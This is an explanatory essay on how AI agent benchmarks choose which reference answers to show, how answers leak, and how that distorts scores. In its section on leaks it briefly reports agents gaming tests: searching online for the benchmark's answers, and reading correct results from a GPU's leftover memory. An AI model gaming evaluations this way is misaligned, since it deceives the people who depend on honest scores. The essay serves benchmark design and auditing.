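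Access to the original program removes several of the difficulties in the fee example. The agent doesn't have to guess a convention if it can construct an input whose result depends on it. For example, it could enter a merchant with sales of €101,000 and refunds of €3,000 and see which rate applies. It also doesn't have to divide a limited set of answers between practice and a final check, because the program gives a new answer for every new input. Memorising answers is also easy to detect, since a stored table fails on the next new input.

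However, even an agent that knows what a program should do in every case still has to design and write it, and some of the originals are very large. Every model did poorly on the large ones, such as FFmpeg, which converts video, and the interpreter for the programming language PHP. They did better on small utilities.

### Choosing what to ask

The agent also has to decide which inputs to try, and the agents in May queried the original program surprisingly little. The four models that Yang and colleagues examined in detail spent 23 to 34 per cent of their actions on it. Claude Opus 4.7 typically issued 157 commands per task, and only about 35 of them queried the original, though one command can try several inputs. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands, about five of them queries. It wrote nearly all its code in one step and in 40 per cent of its runs never changed a file after creating it,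 so it hardly used the unlimited answers available to it to repair its work.

Agents chose to stop in 98 per cent of runs, so the budget was not the obstacle. More work did not guarantee a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about five times as many model calls as Claude Opus 4.7 but came close to solving only half as many programs.

Assuming random inputs gives a rough idea of what 35 queries can miss. If 1 per cent of the inputs an agent might try reveal a certain behaviour, 35 random inputs have a 30 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An agent that reads the documentation and tries each option in turn will do far better than random choice, but only at finding behaviour that the documentation mentions.

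The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some of the tested behaviour is undocumented. Its example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, where the hidden tests use two commands, hrum and kfreq, that do not appear in the documentation the agent receives. Yang and colleagues, however, audited all 200 tasks and found no test that uses an undocumented command or option. They also point out that an agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command as the test. That is true, but an agent that has not seen a command mentioned has no reason to try it.

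If the essay is right about seqtk, one unguessable command makes a task practically unsolvable, because failing a single test means failing the task. This problem is less likely to explain why so few programs passed even 95 per cent of their tests, unless many of the tests involve undocumented commands. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, adds checks for fairness and for duplicate tests. The agent still receives only part of the specification as documentation and must find out the rest by experiment.

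*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) provides evidence that this investigation is a bottleneck. The researchers gave a lead agent a team of helpers and varied which part of the work the helpers did. In one setup, the helpers only explored the original program and planned, while the lead wrote and checked all the code. This team scored as well as one whose helpers took part in every stage, and it cost half as much. Each extra dollar spent on planning raised the score about 1.6 times as much as a dollar spent any other way.

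Even cheap helpers were useful for exploring. A strong lead with weak planners achieved nearly half the improvement of an all-strong team for 14 per cent of the additional cost. When the weak helpers wrote code instead, the team did worse than the lead working alone. Adding planners kept helping as the team grew, but the benefit of adding checkers levelled off after four because they discovered little new about the program.

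Planning in this experiment includes designing the code as well as querying the original, so better questions do not account for all of the gain. A comparison with another benchmark, Commit0-Lite, still suggests that they contribute. In Commit0-Lite, agents rebuild software libraries from an outline of the code and a set of visible tests, so they have less to find out for themselves, and helpers were most useful for writing code. This is only weak evidence, because the benchmark has just 16 tasks and current models already solve most of them.

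None of these experiments measured how much unlimited answers help. Yang and colleagues did not test agents that had the documentation but could not run the original program. The programs are also open source, so a model may remember parts of their code from training. When the researchers required agents to use a different programming language from the original, which makes remembered code harder to reuse, the two Claude Opus models scored lower and the three GPT models scored about four points higher. Memory may therefore have helped some models, but the language itself can evidently also affect an agent's score.

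## How benchmarks choose which answers to show

Few benchmarks can let an agent query a finished program for as many answers as it wants. For most kinds of work, a person has to produce each reference answer, and the benchmark's makers then decide which ones the agent may see. Some publish hundreds and others none. Their choice affects how much an agent can learn before it is scored and what the score means.

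### From hundreds of answers to none

Kaggle contests are among the benchmarks that reveal the most answers. The host gives competitors training data with the correct labels and a test set without them. In the beginners' contest about the Titanic, competitors are told the fate of 891 passengers and have to predict whether 418 others survived. Hosts usually divide the cases at random, so the two groups resemble each other, though in a forecasting contest the test cases normally come from a later period. An agent can fit a method to 700 of the labelled passengers, check it on the other 191, and then repeat this with a different 191. It needs this many because it can learn almost nothing about who tended to survive from one passenger, whereas the bakery's fee alone was enough to suggest the refund rule.

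GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, has 466 tasks. Its makers published the answers to about 165 of them, along with the steps a person took to find each one, and withheld the other 300 or so answers for a leaderboard. The two parts have nearly the same mix of difficulty levels. But the questions cover unrelated subjects, so an agent rarely learns a convention from one answer that matters for another question. It can still use the published answers to learn how to format its own and to check whether its browser and file reader work.

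All the questions in DABstep concern the same payment data and manual, so one known answer can expose a mistake that affects many others. Egg and colleagues built the 450 questions from 95 core questions. The 378 hard ones are variations on only 23 of these, about 16 each, with a different month, merchant or threshold. The public developer set is a small sample that they call representative. They released it so that researchers could try out their software and scoring before submitting, according to their announcement, *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning* (Egg, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA later used the answers to develop an agent's method, which goes well beyond that purpose.

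The submission rules make this possible. According to Adyen/Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, competitors upload a file of answers and may omit the record of how their agent reached them. The organisers tried to validate top-ten entries, but by August 2026 they had closed the validated leaderboard to new entries and announced a second version of the benchmark. The unvalidated leaderboard remained open.

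The first two versions of ARC-AGI put the known answers inside each task. A task gives the agent a few solved pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The agent has to apply the rule to a new grid. A person designed each task and chose the pairs to reveal the rule. An agent that can write code can therefore run a known-answer check on the solved pairs of every task. Each task has a different rule, so what the agent learns about one rule is of little use for the next task.

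### One practice case and a list of what may change

*Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with 408 cases in 35 families of related tasks. Each family has 5 to 17 cases, and the agent practises on one of them, the same one for every method tested. The agent doesn't see the reference solution, but a checker reports how well its attempt did. It also gets a public description of what stays the same within the family and what may vary. In a family about recovering a database from its log of changes, for example, the things that may vary include the log's encoding and the depth of the recovery.

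Such a description partly makes up for having only one case. Suppose the payment company gave its agent a single merchant's fee and added that other merchants might have refunds, higher sales or foreign currency. The agent would at least know which of its rules that fee had not tested, and could ask about them or reread those parts of the price list.

During practice the agent writes instructions while a stronger model comments on its work. New agents then attempt the withheld cases with these instructions. On 155 of these cases, from 22 families, the average share of checks passed rose from 72 per cent without instructions to about 80 per cent with them, and the share of cases with every check passed rose from 32.5 to about 50 per cent. Zhu, Li and colleagues had left out families on which the agent was already nearly perfect, so the gain across all 35 families would probably be smaller.

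The practice case alone does not explain the gain. Agents passed 72.8 per cent of the checks when the stronger model wrote their instructions itself, hardly more than agents with no instructions. The figure was 74.8 per cent when the stronger model commented only after the practising agent had finished a draft. The comments seem to have helped most while the agent could still test them on the practice case.

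### A closed folder of answers

*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), shows no worked examples. Its 1,490 tasks are based on projects that professionals had already completed, in fields from manufacturing to radiology. Each task runs on a virtual computer with separate folders for the input files, the software, the agent's output and the reference answers. The agent can't open the reference folder while it works.

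The input files can still reveal much of what the expert wanted. One task includes a still image of how a finished film shot should look, and another supplies a video of the movements an animated character has to reproduce. Other tasks leave more to professional judgement. In one, the agent has to choose the better of two markings of the same abnormality on each of nine chest X-rays. A few solved cases might show how the hospital's experts decide, but the agent gets only written rules and the two readers' notes.

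Sun, Han and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They attribute this mainly to missing professional knowledge. Worked examples might supply some of that knowledge, and researchers could test this on the benchmark because many of its tasks are versions of the same job. Eighteen tasks ask for machining instructions for different metal parts and share one scoring program. Researchers could show the agent the answer for one part and withhold the answers for the other 17.

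Only 150 of the tasks are public. The makers plan to periodically move private tasks into the public set and retire old ones, so that developers can't tune their agents to a fixed collection. But the main published scores come from the public tasks, so the private pool does not protect those scores.

| Benchmark | How the makers picked the shown answers | How close they are to the withheld tasks | What an agent can learn |
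|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle contests | Usually at random | Same kind of case | Statistical patterns |
| GAIA | With a similar mix of difficulty levels | Same format, different subjects | Answer format, use of tools |
| DABstep | As a "representative" sample | Same data and manual | Conventions, answer format |
| ARC-AGI, first two versions | By hand for each task | Same hidden rule | The rule for that task |
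| *Socratic Skill Learning* | One fixed practice case per family, with feedback but no solution | Same procedure, different conditions | A procedure and where it may need changing |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | None | No shown tasks | Only what the input files reveal |

### Random, stratified, similar or hand-picked

A random sample can miss whole types of task, as it could with the large merchants. Ten random questions from DABstep would include about eight hard ones. If every core question has the same number of variations, those eight would cover only about seven of the 23 hard core questions. The known answers could still help with the other 16, because many questions depend on the same fee rules.

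With stratified choice, the makers could show the answer to one variation of each of the 23 core questions. *Agents' Last Exam* uses this method to choose tasks for scoring. One of its three tiers covers all 55 of the benchmark's fields with 55 tasks.

Nearest-neighbour choice picks the solved task most similar to each withheld one. On DABstep, that would often be the same question about a different merchant. This gives the agent the most relevant help, but it requires a large stock of solved tasks, and the score measures how the agent performs when it nearly always has a close match to consult. Close matches can also mislead. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, they led models to copy steps that did not fit.

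A person can also pick examples for variety. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) describes a benchmark of faults in software that connects models to outside tools. Its makers started with 220 faults with verified repairs and chose 60 candidates that differed from one another as much as possible, including eight to cover areas that were still poorly covered. These were tasks to be solved, but the same approach works for choosing examples. In the fee case, someone who knew where the price list was ambiguous could have exposed both mistakes by showing the agent only the fees for the bakery and the furniture shop. However, this person has to guess which rules the agent will misread.

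### Why shown tasks must not count

An agent's score should leave out the tasks whose answers it was shown. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and shows the agent the answers to ten. The agent copies those ten answers and solves half of the other 40 tasks. If all 50 tasks count, it scores 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. An agent that saw no answers and also solves half the tasks would score 50 per cent. The ten-point difference looks like uplift, although the first agent has learned nothing that helps with a new task.

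If s is the share of tasks shown and p the pass rate on the rest, the score is

s + (1 − s)p,

which exceeds the true rate by s(1 − p). The weakest agents therefore gain the most from copying. With ten of 50 tasks shown, an agent with a true rate of 10 per cent scores 28, and one with a true rate of 90 per cent scores 92. Counting the shown tasks shrinks the gap between them from 80 points to 64.

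DABstep's scored questions may include some with public answers. The announcement calls the developer set "a representative subset of the full test set", which would mean that they do, but Egg and colleagues write in the paper that they released no validation set derived from the hidden data. Even if ten of the 450 scored questions had public answers, copying those answers would add at most 2.2 points.

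Leaving out the shown tasks makes the result slightly less precise. The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the true rate by chance. At a true rate of 50 per cent, it is 7.1 points with 50 tasks and 7.9 points with 40.

### Scoring every task by rotation

When tasks are scarce, an evaluator can use all of them for scoring by rotating which answers it shows. The evaluator divides the 50 tasks into five groups of ten. An agent sees the answers to four groups and is scored on the fifth. A new agent then starts from scratch with a different group withheld, and this repeats until each group has been used for scoring once. No agent is scored on a task whose answer it has seen. In machine learning this is called cross-validation, and Kaggle competitors routinely use it on their labelled data.

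The main drawback of rotation is its cost. With a single split, the agent attempts ten shown tasks for practice and 40 withheld ones for its score, or 50 in all. With rotation, each of the five agents attempts 40 shown tasks and ten withheld ones, or 250 in all. Sun, Han and colleagues report that each attempt by a leading agent at a task in their benchmark costs between $3 and $10. At those prices, rotation would cost $750 to $2,500 instead of $150 to $500, before any repairs and reruns.

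Each agent in this scheme also sees 40 answers, and a company that has only ten wants to know how much ten would help. The evaluator can reverse the scheme by showing the agent one group of ten and scoring it on the other four groups. This again takes 250 attempts, and each task counts four times, each time with a different set of examples. The variation between the five rounds gives some idea of how much the score depends on which ten answers the agent sees.

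Every round has to start without notes, files or memories from the previous ones, since those contain answers to tasks that are about to be scored. The shared file of notes in *Encore* shows how easily an evaluator can overlook this. Closely related tasks should also stay in the same group if the score is meant to cover unfamiliar kinds of question. Rotation produces five scripts, and their average score shows how well the whole procedure works. The company still has to choose one of the five for its merchants, or have an agent write a sixth using all the answers.

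### How answers leak

An agent can benefit from the answer to a withheld task even if nobody meant to show it. Suppose the answers to four of 40 withheld tasks have leaked, and the agent gets those four right and solves half of the rest. It scores 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent. Leaving out the tasks whose answers were deliberately shown doesn't correct this inflated score, because the leaked tasks are still counted.

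Near-duplicate questions are one source of leaks. An easy DABstep question asks which card scheme had the highest fraud rate in 2023. If the agent were shown the answer to the same question for September and then tested on July, it could be right by copying the name if one scheme led in both months. When the answer is a fee, copying fails, and the shown question only helps the agent find the method. That help is a leak if the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can handle a new kind of question, but not if it is supposed to measure whether the agent can repeat a familiar analysis for a new merchant.

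Two questions can also share an intermediate result without looking alike. One hard DABstep question asks how much a merchant's yearly fees would have changed if the merchant had belonged to a different business category. The 220-line reference solution computes the fees under the new category and subtracts the actual fees. If a shown question asked for the merchant's actual fees that year, its answer would supply half of the calculation. The makers have to compare the reference solutions to find such overlaps, because the wording of the questions may not reveal them.

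Sometimes an agent can find the answer on the computer where it works. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, left correct results in the chip's memory, and an agent's program could get them by reading beyond its own part of that memory. Instructions can also reveal answers. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* notes that some task descriptions in earlier benchmarks contained the exact steps of the solution.

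*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, checks for leaks of this kind before any scored run. A program searches the files, the exchanges with the model and the event log for suspicious phrases, and a person reads every hit. On seven tasks the program flagged 348 passages, and none was a real leak. One common cause was the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had made up. The makers deliberately set the program to flag too much, and reading a few hundred harmless passages is worth the modest effort to avoid missing a real leak. However, a phrase search can't find an answer that contains none of the phrases.

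### Answers online and in the model's memory

An agent with internet access may find the benchmark itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports on 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. The logs record some agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, instead of solving the task. Competitors in the Titanic contest don't need the benchmark to find the answers, because the passengers' fates are a matter of historical record.

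Blocking the internet doesn't remove answers that a model memorized in training. Truong and colleagues recount an early sign of this, when GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming site but none of ten recent ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. Such a model can draw on memorized answers even when it is run without worked examples.

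One remedy is to ask questions whose answers have never been published. *TILES* (2026) tests models on changes to companies' business software and labels each task by whether a model could reach the answer without the organisation's private information. If it could not, the answer depends on that organisation's own systems, so the model can't have learned it from public text. The same is true of a company's fees if it has never published them.

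Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a benchmark. In the Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) argues for sharing methods, code and data so that others can examine them. Truong and colleagues propose a compromise: benchmark makers would publish what a benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so, but keep the questions and answers private. Private questions don't stay private indefinitely if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send each question there.

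### What audits have found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Several items concern reference answers. Benchmark makers should verify that the answers are correct, keep them out of the agent's reach, and delete everything left over from one task before the next begins. Seven of the ten benchmarks had tasks that an agent could pass without having the ability being tested, or could not pass despite having it. Seven, not necessarily the same ones, had scoring that accepted wrong results or rejected right ones.

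Some benchmarks had large scoring errors. One benchmark of airline customer service deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and its scoring program counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. An agent that gave only empty replies passed 38 per cent of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input.

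The checklist also warns against test inputs for which a wrong program gives the same output as a right one. For example, the function relu, common in machine learning, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero passes. Likewise, a known fee for a merchant without refunds doesn't help check the refund rule.

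*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) reports that audits still frequently find incomplete scoring programs, harnesses that agents can exploit, leaked data and missing statistical tests. The guide recommends that experts write or specify the tasks, and that benchmark makers test their scoring on control submissions.

The Korean summary *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026) recounts an example of such a trial from the Hugging Face guide. The task was to fit curves to the peaks in measurements of graphene, a form of carbon, and calculate a ratio that indicates how many defects the material has. A script that only read the height of each peak, without fitting anything, got the ratio right on all eight tasks, so the makers added a check on the fitted values. A benchmark that shows some of its answers could use an even simpler control, a script that only repeats the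 shown answers. If that script scores better than guessing, either shown tasks are counting towards the score or the withheld tasks are too similar to the shown ones.

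## Case reports and how realistic the setup is

A team at NVIDIA used about ten of the public answers from DABstep, the benchmark of payment questions, to develop an agent's method. The team's entry took first place on the leaderboard in March 2026.

### Ten questions and a library of functions

NVIDIA's Jiwei Liu, Maximilian Jeblick and Jack Yu built a system with three phases. In the learning phase, a strong model (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) worked through a batch of questions with known answers, such as questions 1 to 10. It could run Python code, inspect the data files and go over the batch repeatedly. It wrote a script for each question and compared the results with the known answers.

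The questions overlap. For example, to compute a merchant's fees for a month, an agent has to look up the merchant's details and find the fee rules that apply, and another question asks only for those rules. So the model looked for one version of each shared function that gave the right result for every question in the batch. It then put these functions into a library with a few short examples of how to use them.

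In the second phase, a smaller and faster model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered the benchmark's questions in a single pass. It had the functions' names and inputs but not their code. Haiku therefore didn't need to work out the fee rules from the manual, but it was also unlikely to detect an incorrect rule in a function.

In the third phase, a strong model reviewed Haiku's work on the test questions. It looked for mistakes in the code and compared Haiku's solutions across similar questions. If Haiku had used conflicting methods for the same type of question, the reviewer decided which was right, without access to the correct answers. The lessons went into Haiku's instructions for later runs.

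| System | Easy questions | Hard questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's system with Haiku 4.5 | 87.5% | 89.95% | 20 seconds |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5, working from scratch | 90.2% | 66.93% | 10 minutes |
| DataPilot (Ant Group) | 86.11% | 87.57% | unknown |
| DS-STAR (Google) | 87.5% | 45.24% | unknown |

These scores mean that NVIDIA's system got 340 of the benchmark's 378 hard questions right and Claude Code got 253. On the 72 easy questions, Claude Code led 65 to 63, which could easily be chance. The 87 additional hard answers may come from correcting only a few mistakes, since getting five or six more of the 23 core questions in the hard set right would be enough.

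The 20 seconds per question don't include the learning and review phases. All 450 questions take 75 hours at ten minutes each and two and a half hours at 20 seconds each, so NVIDIA's approach saves time on the whole benchmark if the other two phases took less than about three days. For a job of only ten questions, it would save at most about an hour and a half before counting those phases, and the learning phase alone could easily take that long.

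### How much the ten answers contributed

NVIDIA published no run of the same system with the same models but without the ten known answers, so the 23-point lead on hard questions does not measure how much those answers helped.

The two systems differed in several other ways. Haiku 4.5 is weaker than Opus 4.5, so the comparison may understate the benefit of NVIDIA's preparation. But Opus 4.6, which is newer than the model in the comparison, may have written part of the library. A strong model could also have written a library from the manual alone. Claude Code wrote new code for each of the 450 questions and could make a mistake each time, whereas a shared function has to be written correctly only once.

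NVIDIA's score doesn't show how well the system handles questions it has never seen. Although the reviewer saw no correct answers, its lessons came from the same questions on which the system was scored. This limitation matters less for the payment company's current batch, because the agent already has the data for all 190 merchants and may compare their fees before submitting them. It matters more if the company wants to run the finished script on next month's merchants without another review.

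The ten answers still probably helped, because they could expose mistakes about rules that the manual only implied. But DataPilot got only nine fewer hard questions right, and NVIDIA doesn't mention in its post whether it used known answers.

### A trusted program as the reference

In several projects from 2026, agents rebuilt existing software or translated it into another programming language, and an older program supplied the reference answers. Carlini's C compiler took nearly 2,000 agent sessions over two weeks and cost about $20,000. It has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, and can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

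Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the feedback they gave. Carlini argues that a checker has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. It also has to be quick, because agents would spend hours running tests if nobody stopped them. The harness therefore offered a random sample of 1 or 10 per cent of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something, and other agents' samples covered the remaining files.

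The comparison with GCC found faults in single files, but some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately, so the agents needed a further search to find them. Having correct answers to check against also didn't overcome all of the model's limits. One agent worked on making the compiled programs faster, but they still ran more slowly than programs compiled by GCC with all its optimisations switched off. For an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes of code, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so GCC compiles that stage instead.

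Test results also poorly predicted how the compiler would do on real projects. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test collections but could not compile any large program. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the finished code for Modular and called it a "competent textbook implementation". Willison (2026) highlights the review's point that AI is taking over the rewriting and translation of existing software.

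*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes such a translation, in which part of the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine was moved from C++ to Rust. The new version's output had to match the old version's byte for byte. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while Kling would have needed several months by hand. It caused no new failures on 52,898 tests from a standard JavaScript collection or on 12,461 of the project's own.

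Kling also ran both versions side by side while browsing the web and compared their output on every piece of JavaScript. Each page provided new reference answers, including for code that no test author had thought of. According to Ladybird (2026), the Rust version was the default on all platforms by the end of February.

The port is weak evidence of what agents can do alone, because Kling decided what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The agents could also read the original source code, which *ProgramBench* forbids. A drawback of requiring identical output is that the Rust code imitates peculiarities of the C++ version and has to copy any bug that affects the output. Kling plans to simplify the code once the project is ready to retire the old version, but the old version will no longer be a valid reference for any change that alters the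 output.

Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends agents for similar jobs in science, such as converting programs written in old dialects of Fortran. Its main example is a Boltzmann solver, a program that calculates how matter and radiation evolved in the early universe. The agent had to write tests based on CLASS, an established solver, and keep running them as it worked. Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* explains that one agent working step by step may suit this job better than a team like Carlini's, because the stages of the calculation depend closely on each other and a small error in one can distort the results of the next.

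### Past decisions as reference answers

Many companies have no trusted program to compare with, but they have records of what they accepted and rejected. At Meta, agents write changes to the company's code, and tests can't check many of them, such as clean-ups. A model acting as a judge helps decide which changes go to human reviewers. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) improved the judge using past changes that Meta had adopted or abandoned. In each of up to five rounds, the judge gives a verdict on each change, a program compares the verdicts with what happened, and a model rewrites the judge's instructions. The known-answer check here tests a set of instructions instead of a script.

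A past decision can be a misleading answer. Meta may abandon a good change because another one replaced it, or because an automatic clean-up closed it. Shahidi and colleagues therefore had another model, the teacher, read each change together with its outcome and discard the case if nothing in the change explained the outcome. They used this method on 512 changes by an agent that tries to speed up code. The teacher discarded 60 per cent of the changes that Meta had abandoned after human review, 32 per cent of those abandoned as drafts, and 5.5 per cent of those adopted.

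The reviewers' comments suggest that the teacher's choices were better than chance but far from perfect. Among the abandoned changes whose comments gave a reason, the reason was a visible problem in 13 of the 19 that the teacher kept and 14 of the 38 that it discarded. In another test, Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the outcomes on 185 changes. The teacher's filtering lowered the share of wrong outcomes from 25 to 20 per cent, so most of the wrong ones stayed in.

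| Test cases | Correct verdicts with old instructions | Correct verdicts with new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 current changes | 10 | 13 |
| 16 changes from older workflows | 12 | 8 |

A gain of three verdicts out of 17 is weak evidence on its own. In a larger set of 43 current changes, including some that helped choose the new instructions, the judge recognised 18 of the 20 adopted changes with the new instructions, up from 12 with the old ones. It hardly improved on abandoned changes, recognising 12 of 23 instead of 11. The old instructions, which the team had fitted to earlier work, remained better on the older changes. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that reference answers lose value as the work changes.

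Sometimes knowing the correct answer doesn't help explain a mistake. Shahidi and colleagues also used changes whose outcomes came from tests, which are more reliable than a decision to abandon a change. When the teacher saw a change and its test result, but not the correct solution, it could explain only one of 13 failures. Human engineers did no better when two teams each reviewed 25 changes that the teacher had been unable to explain. The engineers didn't know that the changes had failed, and each team identified only two or three as incorrect. The fee example is easier because the size of an error there hints at its cause.

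### Code that passed the tests but wasn't ready

A reference answer may also cover only part of what a customer wants. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Developers had already completed these tasks and written tests for them, but the agent could not see the tests. METR's *Research Update* reports that 38 per cent of the attempts passed. METR then examined 15 attempts, and none was ready to be added to the project without changes.

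Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. METR suggests that instructions with good examples from each project might close some of the gap. A finished change from the same project would show an agent what documentation and tests are expected, which it can't learn from a report that its code passed.

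The models are old, but a larger study found the same problem with somewhat newer ones. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the figure doesn't show what they could do with a reviewer's comments.

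To make that adjustment, METR had the maintainers review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, and they accepted only 68 per cent. They lacked some of their usual automatic checks, and standards may have changed since the original decisions. Still, about a third of these reference answers failed a second expert review, though most were close to acceptable.

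### Four questions about real work

A test with worked examples is realistic if an agent would have similar help on the job. This requires answers that exist before the work starts, are correct, come from tasks like the new ones, and may be shown to the agent. DABstep meets all four conditions, so it is a fair model of a monthly fee calculation, but not of an analysis that nobody has done before.

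| Kind of work | Do answers exist beforehand? | Are they right? | Do they resemble the new tasks? | May the agent see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring reports | Usually, from earlier periods | Mostly, but past errors remain | Closely, until the rules change | Usually |
| Software migration | As many as needed while the old program runs | They match the old program, bugs included | Very closely | Usually |
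| Data analysis under house rules | For some questions | If an expert has checked them | Sometimes | Depends on the user's permissions |
| Original research | Not to the new question | Established results are often reliable | Often only loosely | Usually, if published |

Recurring reports are well suited to this kind of check. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe an agent that answers questions about OpenAI's own data. They noticed that employees often ran the same analyses, so they added reusable instructions for jobs such as the weekly business report. An agent with last week's report could rebuild it from last week's data and compare the figures before starting on this week's. It would need the data as they stood when the report was written, because later changes, such as refunds, could make a correct method give a different total.

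Old reports can also contain unnoticed errors. When an employee asked why use of a ChatGPT feature had dipped in December, OpenAI's agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025 and caused an undercount. If an agent had treated the figures from those weeks as reference answers, it would have had to reproduce the undercount to match them. The company can reduce this risk by choosing reports from several periods and telling the agent to flag a mismatch it can't explain instead of changing its method until the figures match.

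Software migration offers the most reference answers, because the old program can produce one for any input. But companies rarely replace a program without also changing what it does. If the payment company's new billing software has to follow a new refund rule, the old software's answers will be wrong for every merchant with refunds. Somebody has to list the intended differences before the agent starts, or the agent will treat each one as a bug and undo it.

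House rules matter most in data analysis, and they are hard to learn from documents. OpenAI has 70,000 datasets, and one employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and others don't. Xu and colleagues wrote correct database queries for a set of important questions, but they use these as hidden checks to score the agent. The agent learns the house rules by consulting employees' past queries and saving corrections for later use. For example, it once failed to select the data for an experiment because it lacked the exact label to search for. It could save that label as a correction.

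A correct query stays useful longer than a correct number, because the company can rerun it on new data to get a new reference answer. But the query goes out of date when the definition behind it changes. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark based on companies' own requirements, describes real tasks as arising from changing business needs, with unstated constraints that outsiders can't see. An agent that matched last year's answers could therefore get this year's question wrong with no sign of the error.

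OpenAI's agent is also limited to data that the person using it may open, so it may be unable to read a worked answer from the finance department when an engineer asks a related question. Passing on the lesson without the answer might get around this. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn past cases into written rules and skills that other agents can use. The researchers aimed to build up expertise, not to protect confidential data, and an agent can't test its script against a rule such as "charge on sales before refunds".

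Researchers can test a method on questions with known answers before using it on a new one. A new Boltzmann solver, for example, should agree with CLASS wherever CLASS is reliable. That agreement is weaker evidence that the solver is right where it is needed, such as for a theory that CLASS doesn't cover. Anthropic also distinguishes work that has a reference program from more open-ended discovery. Without a reference program, researchers depend more on checks that don't need a known answer, such as a proof checker or a repeated experiment.

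### What an answer costs

If no answers exist, somebody has to produce them. Suppose a colleague needs 20 minutes to work out one merchant's fee by hand. Ten fees take three hours and 20 minutes, and another ten for a final check take just as long. In the invented example, the agent got 57 more of the 190 withheld fees right with the ten answers than without them. Correcting 57 fees by hand would take 19 hours, even if the company knew which ones were wrong, so the ten answers save much more time than they take to produce.

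This depends on the size of the batch. With only 20 merchants, preparing ten answers would be half the job. Stronger proof takes much longer, as the 59 matches needed for a 5 per cent bound would take nearly 20 hours. Each answer also takes longer when the tasks are larger. The software tasks in METR's first study took developers 1.3 hours on average, so ten new solutions would take 13 hours. An established project can avoid this work by using finished changes from its history.

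Answers that take little effort to collect tend to be less reliable. Meta's records of adopted and abandoned changes took no extra work to create, but Shahidi and colleagues had to filter them, and the filtering missed most of the errors they had planted. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed two teams that spent months collecting data and having experts label it. One of these teams builds an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers, where public examples are scarce.

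### How often teams have answers ready

The interviews by Pan and colleagues also come closest to field data on how often known answers are available. They cover 20 teams with agents in use or on trial in 2025. Fifteen had no prepared set of tasks with expected outputs. Of the other five, one had experts write the answers from scratch, and four assembled them from existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets.

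Some of the 15 teams without a prepared test set may have had old tickets or reports that they had never turned into one, so the interviews don't show that three-quarters of real work comes without precedents. The 20 teams were also found partly through the researchers' own contacts and don't represent workers in general. A better survey would ask workers about individual tasks, including whether they had a finished example to hand and whether they trusted it.

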